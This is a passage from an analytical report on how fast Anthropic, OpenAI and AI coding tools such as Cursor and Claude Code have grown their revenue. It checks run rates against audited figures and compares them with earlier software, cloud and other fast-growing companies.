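All six quarters pass. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites the press report of OpenAI's first-quarter revenue but warns that such numbers are unaudited and may use different definitions.

OpenAI's annual figures are firmer. Ed Zitron, one of the AI industry's harshest critics, obtained its audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024, and *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) gives $13.07 billion for 2025. Steady growth from a run rate of $2 billion to $6 billion would have produced $3.6 billion in 2024, almost exactly the audited figure. Growth from $6 billion to $21 billion would have produced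 $12.0 billion in 2025, about 8% less than OpenAI booked, so the run rate of "over $20 billion" that it reported at the end of that year was, if anything, conservative.

These matches make it very unlikely that either lab invented its run rates, but they can't settle the gross-net dispute, because a lab that books cloud sales gross does so in both numbers.

The figures also don't show whether the revenue will recur. Anthropic's contracted revenue still to be delivered had risen to $13.8 billion by the end of September, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, but that was less than one quarter's sales. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. It did earn that revenue, around $2 billion, but would lose it if it fully enforced its rules.

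### The sceptics' case

Zitron also doubted Anthropic's numbers, including the $30 billion run rate. His best evidence was a sworn statement by Anthropic's finance chief, filed in court in March 2026, which put the company's total revenue to date at "exceeding $5 billion", as flyingpenguin's *Where’s Ed* recounts. Anthropic had announced a run rate of $14 billion the month before. In *Anthropic Is Not Profitable Unless You Remove Its Costs*, Zitron (2026) argued that the court statement didn't match the company's reported revenues.

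Part of the gap is the difference between a run rate and revenue already earned. The prospectus figures help explain the rest. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, a summary of the prospectus written by ChatGPT, lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. These add up to $5.01 billion, so "exceeding $5 billion" is accurate for the end of 2025. By the date of the court filing, Anthropic had probably earned another $2.5 to $3 billion. The statement was true but out of date, most likely because the finance chief used the last full year's accounts.

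Those annual figures also support Anthropic's early run rates. If its run rate had grown from $87 million to $1 billion at a constant percentage rate over 2024, Anthropic would have brought in $374 million that year, close to the $386 million it booked.

Anthropic's early-April figure of $30 billion falls, as expected, between its average pace in the first quarter ($19 billion) and in the second ($46 billion). Willison had argued in May that people who doubted Anthropic's numbers were wrong, because the company was giving those numbers to investors, and lying to investors would be securities fraud. He expected the real figures to come out when the company filed to go public, and they supported his view.

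Even the leaked figures for Anthropic were close to the filed ones, though Albergotti had warned that leaked figures hardly ever match what companies report once they go public. In May the Wall Street Journal gave the company's first-quarter revenue as $4.8 billion and its projected second-quarter revenue as $10.9 billion. The filed figures were $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion. Zitron, who quoted the Journal's figures in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* in order to attack them, complained that the company was claiming a profit before the quarter had ended. That was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic then reported a larger operating profit than the newspaper had projected.

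Only the annual accounts have been audited. Rijo notes that the figures for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited, and Anthropic booked nearly 90% of all its revenue to date in those months.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up the revenue of many AI companies can also count the same money more than once. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool. The tool's maker pays Anthropic $60 for the use of Claude, and Anthropic pays Google $30 for computing. The three companies record revenue of $100, $60 and $30. Each figure is correct, but they add up to $190, of which only $100 came from a customer outside the industry.

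Counting only what final users pay, here $100, avoids double counting. So does counting what each company keeps after paying the others, which is $40 for the tool maker, $30 for Anthropic and $30 for Google. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoids double counting because neither lab resells the other's models. Adding the revenue of coding tools to that total would reintroduce it.

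Exponential View, a technology research group, estimated that the generative AI industry had a run rate of around $175 billion in June 2026 after removing such overlap, according to Epoch AI. Judging by their figures for April and August, OpenAI and Anthropic then had a combined run rate of roughly $80 billion, which would be a little under half of the industry's total.

Other published totals vary far more than double counting can explain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four commonly cited totals for 2025.

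| Estimate | $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 37 | Generative AI that US businesses knowingly bought, from a survey of 495 decision-makers |
| Sum of sellers' run rates | 100–135 | Worldwide AI revenue disclosed by 68 companies, less overlap |
| IDC | 307 | AI software, services and hardware sold as business solutions |
| Gartner | 1,478 | Everything above plus chips, servers and devices with AI features |

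Gartner includes the full price of a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter in its total, while IDC includes none of it. Dubach gets from each estimate to the next by subtracting what the narrower one leaves out, though he concedes that some of the final agreement is coincidence.

Dubach's sum of sellers' run rates shows how much double counting can inflate a total. Adding the run rates together gives about $386 billion. Most of that is chips, which cloud companies buy and then rent out as AI computing, and removing them leaves about $131 billion. He then subtracts $11 billion for OpenAI models that Microsoft resells and $7 billion for Claude sold through Amazon and Google. After these and other adjustments, his central estimate is $123 billion.

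Both resale deductions are doubtful. Dubach makes clear that the $7 billion is his own assumption. The $11 billion is right only if OpenAI also counts the full price of those sales. If it counts 20% of the price, only about $2 billion appears in both companies' revenue, and the other $9 billion was never double-counted.

Dubach's figure of $123 billion is $52 billion below Exponential View's $175 billion. Dubach used $19 billion for Anthropic, its run rate in early 2026. Using its May run rate of $47 billion instead would add $28 billion and close more than half of the gap.

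### Money that moves in a circle

The labs' investors also supply them and, in some cases, sell their products. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026, and Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud computing over the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $269 billion in total to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three companies that resell its models. PitchBook (2026) warns that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic could lose revenue and capital at once.

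Critics object that much of the industry's revenue is the same money circulating among companies. An AI lab's own revenue is circular only when an investor or supplier buys the lab's products. If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud computing, Amazon's cloud revenue rises by $10 billion, but Anthropic's revenue doesn't change.

According to OpenAI's 2025 accounts, about half of its $34 billion in costs, some $17 billion, went to Microsoft, while Microsoft paid it only $303 million. Another investor, SoftBank, paid OpenAI $867 million. Together, the two investors accounted for about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. If we remove their payments from 2025 and nothing from 2024, OpenAI's 2025 revenue was 3.2 times its 2024 revenue instead of 3.5 times.

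Anthropic doesn't report its investors' purchases separately, but its filing allows an upper estimate for the largest accounts. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%. Over 40% of revenue came through three cloud companies, so at least one of them must have handled more than 10%. Anthropic must therefore be counting the businesses that buy through the cloud marketplaces as its customers, and their purchases aren't spending by Amazon or Google. Even if all five of the largest customers were investors or suppliers and none of their spending was genuine, the remaining revenue would be almost ten times the total for the same months of 2025.

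Anthropic also still has most of the money it raised from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion left, a net outflow of about $10 billion. This doesn't rule out reciprocal deals, in which two companies buy similar amounts from each other and neither runs down its cash.

A cap on the five largest accounts also doesn't limit revenue from start-ups that pay for Claude or GPT with venture capital, since thousands of them could each be spending a little. These start-ups have real uses for the models, and some earn enough from their own users to cover the bill. Others will stop buying tokens when their funding runs out.

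## How fast have AI coding tools grown?

Cursor is the best known of the start-ups that resell the labs' models inside their own products. Its run rate grew from about $100 million in January 2025 to roughly $4.6 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, went from nothing to $2.5 billion in its first year. The two businesses have very different costs because Cursor has had to buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make their own.

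### From code completion to agents

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub introduced Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, in 2021. As a programmer types, Copilot sends the surrounding code to a model, which suggests the next line or two for the programmer to accept or ignore. Cursor, which came out in March 2023, is a complete code editor designed around a model.

An agent does more of the job. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug that logs users out. The model sends a command to search the repository, the folder holding the project's code, and the tool returns the results. The model then opens and edits files, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. In *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Asplund credits the shift to agents to Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, and to the Opus 4.5 model, released that November.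 Cursor (2026) says its product has gone from finishing a few lines to "building AI teammates".

Agents use far more tokens than code completion because the model retains nothing between steps, so the tool has to resend the whole history each time. Suppose a completion request contains 2,000 tokens of code. An agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more in file contents, test results and the model's output. The model processes 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 108,000 at the fiftieth. The 50 steps total almost 3 million tokens, as many as about 1,500 completion requests. A 100-step task takes nearly 11 million.

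The bill grows more slowly than this because labs give a large discount on text that a model has just read. But code completion is also limited by how fast a person types. Agents keep working while the programmer is away, and one programmer can run several at once.

### Cursor's revenue

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, was private until SpaceX bought it in August 2026, so most of its revenue figures come from the press and outside estimates. The table's sources are *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack*, from the research firm Sacra; Asplund's article for Sacra; Komo's company directory page *How much has Anysphere raised?*; and The Decoder's *SpaceX bets 60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*.

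The last figure is the firmest. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that Cursor added $608 million in recognized revenue to SpaceX in the 48 days from August 14, when the purchase closed, to September 30. That rate equals $4.6 billion a year.

| Date | Cursor's run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million | Asplund |
| January 2025 | $100 million | Komo |
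| March 2025 | $200 million | Sacra |
| June 2025 | $500 million | Komo |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | Komo |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Asplund |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | The Decoder |
| End of April 2026 | $3 billion | The Decoder |
| May–June 2026 | about $4 billion | Sacra, Komo |
| August 14 to September 30, 2026 | $4.6 billion | calculated from Ehsan |

Cursor took about 22 months from its public launch to reach $100 million and another ten to reach $1 billion. People often say it reached $100 million in a year, but Asplund's version of this claim counts from when Cursor was already at $1 million.

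Cursor's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, compared with ninefold for Anthropic. Cursor's revenue then more than tripled in the first five or six months of 2026. Its growth seems to have slowed sharply after that. Revenue rose about 15% in three months, from $4 billion in early June to an average of $4.6 billion around early September. At that pace, it would less than double in a year.

I would not put much weight on the exact pace, because the $4 billion is an outside estimate and other figures from that spring are lower. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* (鲍), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives $2.7 billion. But even if Cursor was only at $3.5 billion in June, it has since grown at a yearly pace of about 3 times, much slower than in 2025.

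Forecasters had expected more. Some investors thought Cursor would pass $7 billion by the end of 2026, according to 鲍. In August, Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that Cursor would bring SpaceX about $2.5 billion of revenue in 2026 and $13 billion in 2027 (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX’s $60 billion cursor bet could fuel AI growth*). If Cursor's sales stay at their August–September pace until December, it will add about $1.8 billion to SpaceX's 2026 revenue. Part of that shortfall may be because the analysts assumed the deal would close earlier.

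Much of Cursor's growth came from higher spending per user. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) gives a run rate of $2 billion and more than a million daily users in April, or up to $2,000 a year per daily user. Cursor's basic $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year per subscriber. The difference comes from usage fees, more expensive plans and companies buying for their staff.

### Claude Code, Codex and the other tools

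Claude Code overtook Cursor in revenue in late 2025, according to Asplund. Cursor's revenue was then $1 billion to $1.2 billion, so Claude Code must have passed $1 billion within about ten months of its launch. By February 2026, Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion, $500 million more than Cursor.

That figure predates most of Anthropic's surge in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total run rate rose from $14 billion in February to $81 billion at the end of October. If Claude Code kept the same share of the total, its run rate would have been about $14 billion by then, but its share may have changed. The February figure also depends on how Anthropic divides subscription revenue, since one Claude plan can cover both chat and Claude Code.

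OpenAI released its agent, Codex, in the spring of 2025. Asplund puts Codex's revenue at $1 billion in January 2026, about nine months later. This revenue is also hard to separate from other subscription revenue, because many customers use Codex through a ChatGPT plan.

GitHub Copilot's user numbers are easier to find than its revenue. Asplund puts its revenue run rate at $400 million in November 2024, more than two years after GitHub began charging for it. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers. At list prices of $10 to $39 a month, those subscriptions would bring in $0.6 billion to $2.2 billion a year before discounts.

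The remaining tools are smaller. Cognition, which makes the Devin agent, had a run rate of $492 million in April 2026, according to Asplund. Some of that came from buying Windsurf, a code editor similar to Cursor. Windsurf's run rate was $82 million in July 2025. Replit and Lovable sell agents that build whole websites and apps, largely to people who don't program. Lovable announced in July 2025 that it had passed $100 million, eight months after its launch. Replit passed $100 million in June 2025, nine months after it released its agent, but it had already been selling an online code editor for years.

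| Tool | Time from launch to $100 million | Time from launch to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 22 months | 32 months |
| Claude Code | under 10 months | about 10 months at most |
| Codex | under 9 months | about 9 months at most |
| GitHub Copilot | under 29 months from first charging | not reached by November 2024 |
| Lovable | 8 months | not reached by July 2025 |
| Replit | 9 months from the agent's release | not reached by June 2025 |

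Claude Code and Codex had a head start that the table doesn't show, because Anthropic and OpenAI could offer them to millions of existing users and thousands of existing business customers. Cursor and Lovable started with no customers.

### The economics of reselling tokens

An independent company can lose money on a coding plan that an AI lab can afford to sell. For example, if a subscriber pays $20 a month and their agents use tokens worth $60 at API prices, the independent company pays the lab $60 and loses $40. If those tokens cost the lab $20 to produce, the lab would break even on the same customer at the same price.

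Asplund puts Cursor's gross margin at about -20%, meaning that Cursor spent about $1.20 on the direct costs of serving customers for every dollar of revenue. At a run rate of $4 billion, that would be a loss of $800 million a year before paying engineers. But according to Komo, Cursor reaches a slightly positive gross margin in 2026, with losses on individual accounts and profits on business customers. Both could be right if Asplund's figure is from earlier in the year, before Cursor had moved much of its usage to cheaper models.

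Cursor first tried to fix the problem by changing its prices. Until June 2025 its subscriptions allowed a fixed number of requests, which worked as long as requests cost roughly the same. Agents made those costs uneven, because one request could now set off dozens of steps. Cursor replaced the limit with an allowance of computing priced at API rates. Simplify, a job-search site that profiles employers, says that $20 then bought roughly 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, or about 9 cents per request. Some users spent the whole allowance in a few prompts and got unexpected bills. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologized and offered refunds for surprise charges between June 16 and July 4.

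The change moved the cost of heavy use from Cursor to its customers. It also made Cursor's revenue depend more on how many tokens customers use, as a lab's does. A rise in Cursor's revenue after June 2025 can therefore come partly from the same users paying for tokens that Cursor had previously provided at a loss.

Cursor's other response was to make its own models. According to 鲍, Truell called an urgent all-staff meeting on January 5, 2026, and told employees that Cursor had to do this. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a freely downloadable (open-weight) model by the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further for programming, and released the result as Composer. Cursor says that more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own.

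With Composer, Cursor pays for computing but not for a lab's profit on each token. But training models is expensive, and Cursor had far fewer chips than the labs. This was a large part of the case for joining SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI and owns huge data centers. In its August announcement, Cursor said SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

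Since the purchase, Cursor has belonged to a company with its own models, called Grok. On November 30, SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. Customers can still choose models from other companies, and Ehsan reports that Truell promised to keep that option.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

Before Anthropic launched Claude Code, its executives privately assured Cursor's managers that the tool was more of a research project than a major commercial product, according to 鲍. A Cursor employee told reporters that Cursor's purchases had once made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That can't be true of Anthropic's total revenue. Cursor's run rate was a tenth of Anthropic's at the start of 2025 and about an eighth by the middle of the year, so Cursor would have had to spend three or four times its own revenue on Claude. The employee may have meant a narrower category, such as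 Anthropic's revenue from coding tools.

A lab can also stop selling its models to a coding tool company. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, when OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf. The talks failed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition bought the rest of the company.

OpenAI gave Cursor similar notice a year later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would stop supplying models on November 12 and would not provide any new ones before then. OpenAI said it was doing this because Musk's companies had previously broken its contracts and terms of service. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. Ehsan writes that OpenAI has reportedly postponed the cutoff without setting a new date, which SpaceX has not confirmed.

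IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that labs can now use access to their models against competitors, and that this favors tools and models from the same company. Developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, so the cutoff would be more of an inconvenience for them than a ban.

Estimates of the revenue at stake differ widely. According to Simplify's summary of a Wired article, Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from it. Truell says that OpenAI's models handle only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. If spending were proportional to traffic, 5% would be worth around $250 million a year. The two claims are easier to reconcile if OpenAI's estimate assumed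 further growth, or if customers used its models for long, expensive tasks and cheaper models for the many small ones. Each company also had a motive for its choice of number, since OpenAI wanted to show that its decision was costly and Cursor wanted to reassure its customers.

### Have customers stayed?

Many developers posted on social media in early 2026 that they were canceling Cursor and moving to Claude Code, according to 鲍. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites data from the spending-software company Ramp showing that Cursor's market share fell to 26% in May 2026, down 15 points from June 2025.

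Over those eleven months, Cursor's run rate rose at least sixfold, but it lost market share because the market grew even faster. If Ramp's percentages measure spending and also apply to companies that aren't its customers, total spending on coding tools grew roughly tenfold over the same period.

The cancellations don't seem to have reduced Cursor's revenue from individuals either. Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for 60 billion* puts Cursor's annual revenue from businesses at about $2.6 billion in June 2026. If the total was $4 billion, individuals were paying about $1.4 billion, more than all of Cursor's customers were paying at the end of 2025. Many people may still have left, because a few heavy users on usage-based pricing can replace the revenue from many $20 subscriptions.

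Business customers have been the main source of Cursor's growth. Komo reports that revenue from them tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and that their median contract is worth about $61,000 a year. Digital Applied counts more than 50,000 business customers, which works out at about $52,000 each, roughly in line with Komo's figure.

If these are yearly contracts, customers who signed in early 2026 will first decide whether to renew in early 2027, after the change of owner and name and possibly without OpenAI's models.

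## Is this faster than the fastest earlier software and cloud businesses?

Yes, and the gap is wider at higher revenues. Anthropic's recognized revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Salesforce, which sells online subscriptions to sales-management software and made that business model mainstream, took about 17 years to grow from the first figure to the second. Cursor and other AI coding tools also reached $100 million sooner than earlier start-ups did, but the record times to that level are closer together and depend heavily on the starting date used.

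### Times to $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion

The earlier companies sold different things. ServiceNow makes software for handling a company's internal requests, such as laptop repairs. Slack sells workplace messaging, and Zoom sells video calls. Snowflake stores and analyzes companies' data and charges by use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power.

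The table uses recognized revenue, not adjusted for inflation. Figures for the older businesses come from their annual reports. Each cell gives the time, to the nearest half year, from the product's public release to the end of the first reporting year with revenue above the mark, followed by the growth multiple for that year. For ServiceNow, the time is measured from the company's founding.

| Business | Clock starts | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
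|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | February 2000 | 5 years, 1.8x | 9 years, 1.4x | 18 years, 1.2x |
| ServiceNow | mid-2004 | 7.5 years, 2.1x | 11.5 years, 1.5x | 20.5 years, 1.2x |
| Slack | February 2014 | 3 years, growth not disclosed | not reached before its sale in 2021 | |
| Zoom | January 2013 | 5 years, 2.5x | 8 years, 4.3x | not reached |
| Snowflake | June 2015 | 4.5 years, 2.7x | 6.5 years, 2.1x | not reached |
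| AWS | March 2006 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 11 years, 1.6x |
| Google Cloud | April 2008 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 12.5 years, 1.5x |
| OpenAI | November 2022 | 1 year, over 30x | 1 year, over 30x | 3 years, 3.5x |
| Anthropic | March 2023 | 2 years, 9.4x | 3 years, 12x | 3.5 years, 13x |

OpenAI passed the first two marks in the same year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's revenue at $28 million in 2022 and dates its first billion-dollar year to 2023. Anthropic's last multiple compares the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, as AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) does.

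Revenue data for the cloud businesses have gaps because their owners did not publish the early figures. Amazon first reported AWS revenue separately in 2015, when it was already several billion dollars a year. Alphabet's figures for Google Cloud go back to 2017 and include subscriptions to its office software. For most of Azure's history, Microsoft published only its percentage growth. It first gave a dollar figure in July 2025, when Azure was 15 years old, reporting revenue of more than $75 billion for the year to June, up 34%.

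Salesforce and ServiceNow followed the usual pattern of growing more slowly at each successive revenue mark, but Anthropic's growth multiple rose. Zoom also grew faster at $1 billion than at $100 million, because the pandemic moved offices and schools to video calls in 2020.

Measuring from product release makes the labs look faster than measuring from founding, since both spent years on research first. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and took eight years to reach $1 billion. Snowflake, founded in 2012, took nine and a half. Google was founded in September 1998 and passed $1 billion in 2003, its sixth year, which is about as fast as Anthropic, founded in 2021. Of the two labs, only Anthropic reached $10 billion faster from founding than Google, which took a little over eight years and got there in 2006. OpenAI took ten years.

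### Run rates against booked revenue

Popular comparisons often set a lab's run rate against an older company's recognized revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*, for example, reports that Google grew from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005, and that Anthropic added nearly four times as much in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But Google's figures are recognized revenue for whole years, while Anthropic's growth is a rise in run rate from $9 billion to $30 billion.

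Measured the same way as Google's, Anthropic's twelve-month revenue rose from $4.6 billion at the end of December to $8.9 billion at the end of March. Anthropic therefore added $4.4 billion in one quarter, about three-quarters of what Google added in three years. That is still remarkably fast growth, but the ratio of Anthropic's increase to Google's is now less than one, down from almost four.

Axios also compares the decade Snowflake took to reach $1 billion, counted from its founding, with Anthropic's three years. After the general release of its product, Snowflake took six and a half years to bring in $1 billion of revenue in a single year, while Anthropic took under three. Anthropic's run rate reached $1 billion less than two years after Claude's release, according to Anthropic (2025).

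### The race to $100 million

Before the AI coding tools, the record for reaching $100 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) belonged to Wiz, an Israeli company whose software finds security holes in its customers' cloud systems. Wiz's *$100M ARR in 18 months* says the company reached $1 million of ARR in February 2021 and $100 million in about July 2022. The payroll company Deel held the previous record, at 20 months.

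Both records start at $1 million of ARR, so they leave out the time spent building a product and finding the first customers. CTech's *Wiz sets sights on $1 billion in revenue* gives March 2020 as Wiz's founding date, so Wiz took about 28 months from founding to reach $100 million. That is close to Cursor's 22 months, and some of the difference arises because Cursor's months are counted from release rather than founding. Lovable, at eight months from launch, was more clearly faster than the earlier companies.

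Anthropic and Wiz differ far more in how fast they grew after reaching roughly $100 million. Wiz's *The Road to $1 Billion in ARR* announced $350 million less than four years after the company's founding, so Wiz grew about 3.5-fold in at most 20 months after reaching $100 million. Anthropic's run rate rose 57-fold in 19 months, from $87 million in January 2024 to more than $5 billion in August 2025.

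### Investors' benchmarks

Venture capitalists have long had a rule for how fast a good software company should grow. The best-known version comes from Neeraj Agrawal, an investor at Battery Ventures, in *Helping Entrepreneurs “Triple, Triple, Double, Double, Double” to a Billion-Dollar Company* (Agrawal, 2015). The rule was already circulating by early February 2015, when Cummings (2015) summarized it for other founders in *Triple, Triple, Double, Double, Double*.

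The rule starts once a company has $2 million of ARR, which Agrawal says usually takes a year or two after it has found a product that customers want. ARR should then triple twice, to $6 million and $18 million, and double three times, to $36 million, $72 million and $144 million. That is a 72-fold rise over five years, or an average multiple of about 2.35 a year. Agrawal thought the company could then be worth $1 billion and might be ready for the stock market.

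Agrawal named seven listed companies that had roughly followed this path, including Salesforce, ServiceNow, Workday and Zendesk. Salesforce's early revenue fits this pattern. It was about $5 million in the first year of sales, then $22 million, $51 million, $96 million and $176 million in the next four years. Revenue roughly quadrupled in the second year and about doubled in each year after that.

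The seven were all successes, and Agrawal had worked with at least two of them, Marketo and Omniture, as an investor. He offered the path as a way to reach a billion-dollar valuation and did not claim that most companies could follow it. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz provides a better guide to ordinary success, although his sample also includes only companies that went public. He used public filings to calculate the median revenue of 41 listed SaaS companies by age. The median was $11 million in the third year after founding, $25 million in the fourth and $55 million in the fifth.

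Anthropic's recognized revenue grew 112-fold in two years, from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. That is more growth than Agrawal's rule requires in five years, and Anthropic's starting revenue was twenty times the rule's.

By 2025 investors were asking whether Agrawal's rule still made sense. Tunguz argues that fast-growing AI companies make fundraising harder for companies growing at the older pace, because investors now compare them with AI growth rates. Tunguz also writes that a company used to be ready to go public with $100 million of revenue growing at 50% a year, and that the expectation is now closer to $300 million at the same growth rate. A company that reaches $144 million by following Agrawal's rule would have to double its revenue again to get close to $300 million.

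Tunguz doubts that the new standard is settled. Boards are pressing managers to adopt AI before the returns are clear, and he asks whether customers will leave when the urgency fades. He also gives a reason why larger contracts could last. Software that replaces labor can save a customer much more than software that streamlines an existing process, so its seller can charge more from the start. In his version of the rule, revenue triples three times and doubles twice, which would take a company from $2 million to $216 million, 50% more than Agrawal's total.

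In February 2026, Walker (2026) told founders in *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* that Anthropic's growth explained why some investors were "demanding ridiculous growth figures". Walker runs research at Carta, which sells software to start-ups and their investors. All these writers work in or for the venture business, where investors can use a higher benchmark to bargain. A founder whose company grows threefold may accept a lower price for a share of it after hearing that this is now slow. The benchmarks are good evidence of what investors ask for, but weaker evidence of how fast the typical AI company grows.

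### Epoch AI's search beyond software

Software companies may be too narrow a group for comparison. In October 2025 Epoch AI looked for US companies that had gone from less than $1 billion of revenue to more than $10 billion in three years, at any time in the previous fifty years. It found four: Uber, Google, Moderna, which sold Covid vaccines, and Cheniere Energy, which exported natural gas during a boom.

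Google's revenue in 2005, the last of its three years, was $6.1 billion, or about $10 billion in 2024 dollars. Uber and Cheniere also need this adjustment to qualify, though the article mentions 2024 dollars only in some places. The last column of this table adjusts the companies' reported revenue for inflation using the US consumer price index.

| Company | Revenue at start ($ billion) | Three years later ($ billion) | Three years later, in 2024 dollars ($ billion) |
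|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2002 to 2005 | 0.4 | 6.1 | about 10 |
| Uber, 2014 to 2017 | 0.5 | 7.9 | about 10 |
| Cheniere, 2015 to 2018 | 0.3 | 8.0 | about 10 |
| Moderna, 2018 to 2021 | 0.1 | 18.5 | about 21 |

Without adjusting for inflation, Moderna is the only earlier company that grew from under $1 billion to more than $10 billion in annual revenue within three years. OpenAI did so in three years, from $28 million in 2022 to $13.1 billion in 2025. Anthropic took two, from $386 million in 2024 to far more than $10 billion in 2026. Moderna was still faster, going from $0.8 billion to $18.5 billion in a single year, but its revenue fell to about $3 billion in 2024 as the pandemic faded.

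Epoch AI found no company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in three years. The fastest US companies, Tesla and Meta, took seven. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight years, Walmart nine and Google ten. The group's median growth over these periods was a factor of 1.3 a year. Tesla's ranking is slightly too favorable, because it reported revenue of about $98 billion for 2024. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five years, measured in 2024 dollars.

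The same search found very few companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Nvidia did it two years in a row, starting from about $28 billion, as AI companies bought its chips. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices jumped. The Gilead and Cheniere figures are not adjusted for inflation, although the $10 billion threshold is in 2024 dollars. Revenue at both companies stopped growing and then fell over the next two years.

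OpenAI is about to join this list. It booked $13.1 billion in 2025 and about $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it needs $3.8 billion in the last quarter to double its 2025 revenue. At a run rate of $50 billion, it would take in more than $12 billion that quarter. Anthropic is closer to $100 billion. Its revenue over twelve months passed $10 billion around April 2026 and was $35.3 billion by the end of September. If it stayed at its October run rate for a year, it would take in $81 billion. It has until 2033 to reach $100 billion faster than Tesla and Meta did.

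Nvidia's revenue growth is still larger in dollars. Its revenue rose by about $70 billion in the year to January 2025, from $61 billion to $131 billion. The two labs' combined revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $55.6 billion.

Epoch AI did not have a complete database of company revenue. Its researcher asked three AI models (GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), spot-checked their answers by hand, and invited readers to send in faster cases. This search could easily have missed a company, particularly a private one. Epoch also left out growth that came mainly from mergers. That was sensible, since Morgan Stanley notes in a follow-up to its study of historical growth rates that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies.

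Epoch AI points out that round-number thresholds also distort the ranking. Nvidia took eight years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue, but growth was fairly ordinary in six of those years and extraordinary in the other two. Measuring growth from the same starting size avoids this distortion.

### Growth at equal age and equal size

The next table compares the companies both ways, using recognized revenue that is not adjusted for inflation. The second column gives revenue in roughly the third year after the product's release, which for Google is counted from the launch of its AdWords advertising service in October 2000. The other columns give the growth multiple over the following year from three starting levels of revenue. The labs' 2026 figures cover less than a full year and are labeled as such.

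| Business | Revenue in third year ($ billion) | Growth from $0.4–0.6 billion | Growth from $3–5 billion | Growth from $9–18 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0.05 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| ServiceNow | not disclosed | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Slack | 0.1 | 1.6x | | |
| Zoom | under 0.06 | 4.3x | 1.1x | |
| Snowflake | under 0.1 | 2.1x | 1.3x | |
| Google | 1.5 | 3.3x | 1.9x | 1.6x |
| AWS | not disclosed | not disclosed | 1.7x | 1.4x |
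| Google Cloud | not disclosed | not disclosed | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| OpenAI | 13.1 | skipped within 2023 | 3.5x | 1.7x in nine months |
| Anthropic | 8.9 | 12x | 7.3x in nine months | 3.9x in six months |
| Both labs together | | | 4.3x | 3.1x in nine months |

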